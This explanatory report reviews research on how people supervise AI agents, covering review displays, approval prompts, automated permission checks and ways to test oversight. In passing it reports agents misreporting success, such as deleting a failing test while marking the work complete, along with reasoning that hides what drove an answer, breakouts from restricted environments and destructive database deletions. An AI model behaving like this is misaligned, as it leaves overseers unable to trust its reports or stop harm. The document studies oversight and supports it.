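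In the first study, 12 people ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Participants also found the record long and repetitive, which made it hard to catch up after looking away.

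The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand and asked 12 people whether an agent's finished answers were correct. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet, which of them the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
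|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7 min 7 s |
| Summary with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9 min 2 s |

Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. But participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's approach was reasonable. A reasonable approach can still include a wrong number, and a flowchart shows the approach more clearly than the number.

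For the third study, the researchers combined the requirements and assumptions with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement or assumption led to the relevant entry. Twelve new participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with this display and 73 percent with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that participants improved only at judging the correct answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

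When participants caught an error, they took 3 minutes and 50 seconds with the new display and 4 minutes and 31 seconds with the old one, though the study was too small to rule out chance. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one. This may be partly because the researchers put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's record claimed it was met, even if the claim was false.

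Confidence was also a poor guide for the 36 people in the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the tests didn't detect. For example, a program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

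Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39 percent, and had far less trouble with visible failures. For 79 percent of the hidden faults they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had found the fault.

The researchers traced how far each check had got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
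| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults by inspecting the code. Almost everyone did some checking, and the largest loss came from checking the wrong thing. In 23 cases, participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its own work. They could have exposed the refund fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have added up to zero.

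A display could help by listing what the tests have not covered. An entry such as "refunds: not tested" gives people something specific to try, when "all tests passed" might have encouraged them to stop checking. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting untested requirements but haven't yet tried it.

Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17 percent, while experience with agents made no significant difference. Participants also improved with feedback, fixing 28 percent of hidden faults in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results.

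A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference is tentative. The success rate also ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, so 39 percent is not a general detection rate for coding agents. The consistently high confidence is more likely to carry over to other work, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something similar with a different kind of agent.

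### Treating the plan as the work

Many supervisors don't watch an agent while it works. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing coding agents' plans, cites interviews in which experienced developers described real-time monitoring as one form of oversight but rarely did it. These developers may see only the plan at the start and the result at the end.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied how software developers supervise coding agents and which rules of thumb they use. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers in the study treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and probably work in most sessions. The experiment with hidden faults shows how the assumption about tests fails.

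The first shortcut can fail in two ways. The agent may depart from the plan, as the storage agent did when it turned to databases. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted the display to mark any changes the agent made to its plan. The agent may also follow the plan exactly, but the plan may rest on a mistake. If the storage plan had included the step "remove unused databases", deleting the shop's database would have matched it. *Waypoint* similarly objects that step lists don't show which steps rest on guesses about the code.

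A better plan would show whether each step is based on something the agent has checked or something it has assumed. The step would read "remove databases that appear unused based on their names; last use not checked". A supervisor could correct the step before the agent changes anything, which is the main advantage of reviewing a plan.

### Comparing the displays

Each kind of display is useful for some purposes and misleading for others.

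| Display | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Reconstructing what happened | Too long to read as the agent works, and may list commands without their results |
| Summary | Catching up quickly | Can omit the decisive action |
| Plan | Stopping a bad approach before it starts | Hides guesses and may be out of date |
| Explanation | Comparing the agent's reasons with what the supervisor knows | Can make a wrong action look sensible, and may not be the real reason |
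| Highlighted departures | Directing attention to a few entries | Misses harmful actions that look normal |

Software can compare each action with the agreed plan, the agent's permissions or its past behaviour, and highlight the actions that don't fit. After the storage agent has deleted a thousand log files, deleting another is routine, but a command to delete a database stands out. If the software highlights 2 percent of the 412 entries, the supervisor has about eight to read.

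Highlighting unusual actions will often flag harmless ones, such as an agent's first visit to a new folder. It can also miss dangerous actions that look familiar. For example, if the agent deletes an old database every week, deleting the live one would look normal. It is safer to add a fixed rule that highlights every irreversible action, however common it is.

### Whether an agent's account of itself is accurate

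All of these displays depend on records that may be wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant ordering pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

Summaries can also introduce errors, because the agent decides what to include. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent. At that rate, a developer who runs ten sessions a day would meet about one such case a week. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests, couldn't get one of them to work, and deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but its final summary, a few lines below, left the deletion out and marked the conversion as complete.

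Written reasoning, usually called chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring it for signs of intended misbehaviour. They also warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and might not remain possible. Another AI system usually reads the reasoning, since an agent can write far more than a supervisor has time to read.

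A system's reasoning can look complete and still omit what determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They took the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, then checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. In the two models tested, both now old, the reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

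As with an agent's reports of success, finding no sign of a problem in the reasoning is reassuring only if the reasoning would usually reveal one. Suppose one action in 20 has a serious problem, and the reasoning never indicates a problem that isn't there. If it reveals 90 percent of the real ones, finding nothing reduces the probability of a problem from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If it reveals only 25 percent, the probability falls to 3.8 percent. Either way, a problem that does appear in the reasoning is worth acting on.

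The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks how well such monitoring works. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

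One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measured what models can do on instruction, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

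OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect the trend to continue. Its researchers found that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give a model more control over what it writes. They call their measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

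In AISI's simulations, monitors that saw only the actions were also less successful at catching recent models that broke out of a restricted environment, although they still caught nearly all the breakouts that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网.

The most important information on a supervisor's display should come from outside the agent. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its action. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only four clearly described a validator independent of the agent. Developers may have independent checks that they don't publish, so the study can't establish how common such checks are.

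### More detail or less

Supervisors may need more detail because errors tend to be small. A general account of the work would leave out the estimated ticket price, the ignored refund and the failed check at entry 371. A supervisor who reads only summaries may also lose the knowledge needed to judge them, just as some developers have lost the knowledge needed to judge the code they review.

One reason to show supervisors less is that they don't read it all. At five seconds an entry, the 412-entry log takes 34 minutes to read, which is enough time to clear out the storage by hand. More evidence can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as the third Magentic-UI study suggests.

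Both arguments fit into one formula. A display leads the supervisor to an error only if it contains some sign of the error and the supervisor notices that sign:

P(found) = P(shown) × P(noticed if shown)

A designer can cause supervisors to miss errors by showing them too much detail or too little. As an invented example, suppose a raw log contains signs of 95 percent of errors, but supervisors notice only 20 percent of those, so they find 19 percent of all errors. If a short summary shows 30 percent of errors and supervisors notice 80 percent of those, they find 24 percent. If a decision summary shows 70 percent and they notice 70 percent of those, they find 49 percent.

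One way to choose is to show only information that could change what the supervisor does. If an agent is about to delete a database, that includes the time the database last received data, but not the number of log files the agent has deleted. The supervisor would stop the deletion if data had arrived two seconds ago.

Experienced users seem to want this kind of selection. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 people, nearly all of whom used coding agents at least weekly. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey records only preferences, and the Magentic-UI experiments showed that people can like a display without catching more errors with it.

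The right amount of detail depends on how easily the action can be reversed. One line is enough for a change that the supervisor can reverse in a minute. Before an irreversible action, the supervisor should see the full decision summary, which takes 20 seconds to read, with each line linked to the log entry behind it.

Other people need different parts of the same record. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a developer may need the full sequence of actions, while someone whose booking an agent has cancelled may need only that action, the authority for it, the organization responsible and a way to have it corrected. They recommend giving each group its own view, linked to the same record by a common identifier. A customer complaining about a missing order could then quote the identifier, and an engineer could use it to find entry 371.

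## Does asking a person to approve each action catch the dangerous ones?

A person asked to approve each action will usually miss the dangerous ones if requests come often and nearly all are harmless. In a 2026 experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people who approved a coding agent's commands one at a time stopped about one dangerous command in seven. An automated check stopped about eight in nine of the same commands. People seem to do better when dangerous requests are common and the prompts describe them in plain language, but coding agents seldom write prompts that way.

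### How an approval prompt works

A coding agent acts by calling tools, for example to edit a file or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The software around the agent can hold each call until a person approves it. In the manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent reads and searches files freely, but the user sees each proposed file change or command and approves or refuses it before it takes effect. The user can also choose "don't ask again", which permits similar commands from then on.

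To answer an approval prompt well, the user has to work out what the command will do and whether the task calls for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Of the 290 user reports analysed in the paper, 31 involved an uninformative prompt. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session.

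The storage agent's approval prompt would show a command to delete orders-copy-2, but not that the company's shop runs on that database, unless the prompt came with something like a decision summary.

Many developers say they don't read permission requests closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle them. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent skim them, and 21 percent approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that checking everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

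Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent did. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace checking the approval prompt, because the code may not show that the agent deleted a file or read a password.

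Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, so more warnings about the dangers of agents are unlikely to solve the problem.

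### Why people miss rare dangers

Like people who approve each action, airport screeners and radiologists look for something dangerous that is almost never there. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

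People might miss rare targets because they see them less clearly (lower sensitivity) or because they want more evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large rise in the threshold but no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, so the average may be exaggerated. The rare targets mostly appeared in 2 to 5 percent of trials, and dangerous commands are probably rarer than that.

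Raising the threshold isn't foolish. If b is the base rate, d′ the searcher's sensitivity, and both kinds of error cost the same, the best threshold is

t = d′/2 + ln((1 − b)/b) / d′

For a searcher with a sensitivity of 3, the best threshold is 1.5 when half the images contain targets, and the searcher misses about 7 percent of targets. When only 1 percent of images contain targets, the best threshold rises to about 3.03, and the searcher misses 51 percent of targets but raises hardly any false alarms. Wolfe's participants missed 30 percent, so they were more cautious than a searcher using that threshold.

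But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a base rate of 1 percent drops back to 1.5. The user of a coding agent feels the two errors very unequally, because refusing a harmless command delays the work at once, while the harm from approving a dangerous one may come later or fall on someone else.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect is larger when people learn after every trial whether they were right. Nearly every trial has no target, so they keep learning that "nothing there" was correct. Approving a command and watching the work continue may have a similar effect.

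People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that there is no target. Someone answering an approval prompt might similarly read the start of a long command and skip the end, where the name of the database is.

Getting people to search more carefully is hard. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they haven't looked at. Adding extra targets did reduce misses, but mainly of targets that resembled the added ones.

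Participants in these experiments are trying to find the target, but computer users can stop looking altogether, because people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. This effect is called habituation. When Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains in 2015, activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a security warning appeared. In a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17 percent of people paid attention to the permissions an Android app requested during installation. Approval prompts are subject to both problems, because each prompt usually looks like the previous one, which was almost certainly harmless.

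### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with its automated check's decisions on the same commands.

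| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the totals and the two cases of disagreement, 800 and 6, and the other two numbers follow by subtraction. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so people would have added little. They refused about 5 percent of the commands that the check let through and 15 percent of those it blocked, so they weren't making up for its weaknesses. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands.

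Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more other prompts. The check did equally well throughout. Habituation would produce such a decline, although Anthropic doesn't say whether each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point. Fatigue can explain only part of the poor result, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on.

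With so many testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way at work. The testers may have been careless because they used an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone catches one in seven or a few people catch nearly all the ones they see.

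Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, and it doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Engineers working on their own live database may well catch more than 13.6 percent. But they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the check, so the check's advantage over routine clicking is probably real.

People did much better in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions.

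The requests were in plain language and nearly four in ten were overreach, which made the task easier than checking shell commands. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the wording or the base rate mattered more. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome.

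Yan also tested whether people would refuse more if they saw fewer harmless requests. For another 44 people, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. Although 70 percent of their prompts concerned overreach, these participants blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions, no more than the people who saw every request. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to develop in either group. Fewer prompts might help more over a whole working day, but this study doesn't show that they would.

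### Why approval rates don't measure vigilance

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many of them click without thinking. They may well do so, but the number alone can't show it. If b is the share of requests that are dangerous, f the share of harmless requests that users refuse and h the share of dangerous ones they refuse, then

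approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − h)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3 percent of the harmless ones, perhaps because they prefer another method. They would approve 96.9 percent of all requests if they caught every dangerous one and 97 percent if they caught none, so the approval rate barely depends on whether they catch the dangerous requests.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic interprets as closer scrutiny. They must at least be reading enough of the plans to have an opinion. But a user can reject a plan because it is too complicated or because they forgot to mention something, and this wastes no work because the agent hasn't started carrying out the plan. A user who often rejects plans for such reasons may still overlook a dangerous step in one they approve. To measure vigilance, researchers need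 to know which requests were dangerous, as they did in the two experiments.

Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic's data on settings show that 62 percent of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

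Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and a model graded the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

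This comparison is observational, since users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses the automated check for most work but verifies each action by hand on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

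The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has six harmful sessions in 10,000, and the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones. Then 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged automated ones are harmful, although the two modes are equally dangerous. The data are consistent with the experiment, but they can't establish that the automated check reduced harm.

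### Letting software screen the actions

Claude Code's automated check is called auto mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts the agent's actions:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Runs without a check |
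| Changing files inside the project folder | Runs without a check, since the user can review and reverse the change later |
| Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and other tools | A separate AI model allows or blocks the action |

The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders, this time reasoning in writing, and the second decision is final. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve a bad action.

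After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The software goes back to asking the person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no person is available at that point, as in a scheduled job, it ends the session.

In tests of an early version, the first decision alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4 percent. At that rate, false blocks alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, so a run of three usually means that the agent keeps attempting something the check blocks.

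The second decision also let more of the dangerous actions through. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the complete check missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

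The storage agent could pass the check in the same way. Its user asked for two terabytes of free space, and the check might treat that as consent to delete a database. A user can reduce the ambiguity by writing down what the agent may do, for example "delete only expired logs and old backups". *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that such statements improved automated checks in tests based on Claude Code and two other coding agents.

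OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no approval. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent, rather than a person, reviews the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions need approval as before.

In an illustration OpenAI based on its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. After four of the denials the agent finds a safer way, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. The user therefore answers three prompts instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required.

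### What the person no longer sees

The user no longer sees the 713 approved actions before they run, and may never learn about the four that the agent replaced with something else. Most of these are of no interest, but some would have helped the user follow what the agent was doing. They will need that understanding when they have to answer one of the three questions, perhaps after hours of unattended work.

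If the check misses a dangerous action, the action runs immediately, with no second chance to stop it, and the session looks the same as one in which nothing went wrong. The rule about three or 20 blocks doesn't help, because it counts only the actions that the check stopped. A user can discover a missed action only from its effects or the log, and according to Wu and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers log or audit their agents' actions. Backups and narrow access rights therefore matter more with an automated check than with an attentive person. An agent that has no right to delete the orders database can't delete it, even if the check lets the attempt through.

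Agents may also attempt more dangerous actions because they do more work. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116. If those rates held in practice, agents could attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions with the check before more got through than with manual approval. A supervisor who catches 95 percent of dangerous actions by hand would be worse off with the check even if agents attempted no more of them. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

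### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users tend to approve individual actions less often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's study of Claude Code, says that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

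Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users give the agent more freedom and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it is also partly necessary, because users who aren't asked to approve each action can't refuse one and have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

However, developers interrupt agents mostly because of the quality of the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54 percent because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34 percent intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users have time to notice a bad approach if the agent spends ten minutes on it, but a deletion may take only a second, which can be too fast for them to stop it.

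Developers who gave their agents more freedom were also more likely to approve actions without close review when prompted, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. The higher interruption rate among experienced users isn't evidence that they catch more dangerous actions, though they may direct their agents better.

### Whether to drop the prompts, keep some or redesign them

Anthropic argues that routine prompts should go because requiring approval for every action slows the work without necessarily making it safer. The experiment supports this for people who click through prompts in long sessions. The developer Simon Willison accepts the point about prompts but is less confident about the check that replaces them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) notes that the check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous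 commands. He wants more independent tests and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

Others would keep prompts for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that works roughly this way. Its agents read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to submit a computing job or to write elsewhere in the user's home folder. Those writes always need approval because one could change the agent's own permission settings.

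Asking less often means the user can spend more time on each request. A user who spends three seconds on each of 100 requests could spend 30 seconds on each of ten in the same total time, which is long enough to read a full decision summary. A larger share of the requests would also be dangerous, so the rare-target effect should be weaker.

Yan's third group shows that choosing the right categories isn't enough. These 35 people first decided whether the assistant could spend money, send messages, delete things or read private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Together, the rules and the people blocked about 40 percent of the overreach, less than the 60 percent that people blocked when they were asked about every action. Some participants joined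 this group without random assignment, but the result still suggests that a prompt may not protect people even when they asked for it.

The "never" rules did work, because they didn't depend on anyone's attention. So for some irreversible actions, a ban is better than a prompt. Engineers at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, for example, block commands that delete whole folders, according to Vorwerck. Someone who needs to delete a folder can still do it by hand.

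Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should redesign the whole oversight process around the supervisor's attention. They sum up their version of Bainbridge's argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals as a sign of good work, tired users may teach the agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim.

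Their proposals start with the approval prompt. For a serious action, the software could ask the supervisor to record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption behind the approval. It could also group related actions so that the supervisor reviews a finished piece of work instead of 40 separate commands. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and avoid assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from granting them quickly.

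This is a position paper, and nobody has tested its proposals together on people who supervise agents. Enforced waiting failed in visual search, which suggests that slowing people down won't be enough. Asking the storage agent's user "When did this database last receive data?" is more promising than making them wait five seconds, because they can't answer without checking.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike designs that make them think harder. People who already switch off ordinary prompts will probably switch off demanding ones too, if they can. An employer can require demanding prompts for a few serious actions, but must then give people time to answer them. A developer whose manager counts only finished work has an incentive to type the first answer that dismisses the prompt.

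## How can one test whether the signals work?

The most direct test is to put known dangers in front of supervisors during their ordinary work and count how many they stop in time. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. Most tests of alerts and displays measure something easier, such as the share of alerts that are true, but a signal can do well on such a measure and still prevent very little harm.

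### The signal, the person and the outcome

In this invented example, a company replaces the monitor that checks its AI agents for dangerous deletions. The agents attempt 50 such deletions in the month before the change and 50 in the month after.

| What is measured | Measure | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Alerts in the month | 400 | 50 |
| Signal | True alerts | 40 (10%) | 45 (90%) |
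| Signal | Warning time before the deletion | 40 s | 40 s |
| Person | True alerts noticed | 34 | 43 |
| Person | Median time to respond | 28 s | 52 s |
| Person | Harmless actions stopped | 20 | 2 |
| Person | Workload rating out of 100 | 62 | 38 |
| Outcome | Dangerous deletions stopped in time | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The new monitor lets through nearly twice as many deletions as the old one, even though it is more accurate and bothers people less. The old alert showed when the database had last received data. The new one shows only a risk score, so supervisors have to look up the rest, and most finish after the 40 seconds are over. A manager who tracked only false alerts and workload would miss the extra deletions and call the change a success.

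Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight as the reduction in how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The number of deletions stopped is only a rough measure of this. If the company could have restored 20 of the 27 databases from backups, the old alerts prevented seven permanent losses. Serious harm is also rare, so a year without any may just be luck. Testers therefore usually measure the person overseeing the system, or create the danger themselves.

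### Freezing a simulation

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures what a supervisor knows at a given moment. It works as follows:

1. The supervisor runs a realistic simulation with the display under test.
2. At a moment the supervisor can't predict, the tester freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
3. The supervisor answers a few questions about the situation.
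4. The simulation resumes, and the tester repeats the freeze several times.
5. The tester scores the answers against the simulator's own record.

Someone supervising six agents might have to say which are changing live systems, which has departed from its plan, and which will need help in the next five minutes. These questions test perception, comprehension and projection respectively. If people answer the first correctly but the second badly, the display shows them the facts without helping them understand them.

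However, the score depends on memory, so a supervisor who has forgotten a number but could find it in two seconds gets no credit. Freezing also interrupts the work, and people who know what the questions will be may study the screen for the answers. Another method, SPAM, leaves the screens on and times how long the supervisor takes to answer, but answering then takes attention from the work.

Endsley's (2021) *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* compared the two methods on their sensitivity and on how well they predict performance. Those are the right criteria for any such measure, because a score is useless if it stays the same whatever the display, or if it changes but is unrelated to how well people perform. Salmon's older review, *Situation awareness measurement*, found that no valid and reliable technique had yet emerged for military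 command and control, where the work is spread over many people and places.

### Rating the workload

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, or during it, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how badly they think they performed, effort and frustration. They then go through the 15 possible pairs and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight w, and with ratings r,

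workload = Σ wr / 15

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 990, so the workload is 66. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here would be 50. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) compared the weighted and unweighted versions in an online study and found that the weighted version gave more insight with a reasonable burden on participants. A tester can compare two displays with either version, as long as both displays are scored the same way.

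Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and judged the workload scale easy to use and reliably sensitive to differences that matter in experiments. But a supervisor who was idle for 50 minutes and overwhelmed for 10 may report a moderate workload if asked at the end of the shift, so testers should ask straight after the busiest period. A low rating also doesn't show that people would notice a danger.

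### Replaying past incidents

Engineers can test a new signal by replaying a real emergency. They feed the recorded readings into the new software at their original speed and note when each alert sounds. They then put supervisors who don't know the incident in front of the screens and time how long they take to find the cause. Engineers also need to replay ordinary days, because a rule that would have caught the incident may also sound an alert forty times a week when nothing is wrong.

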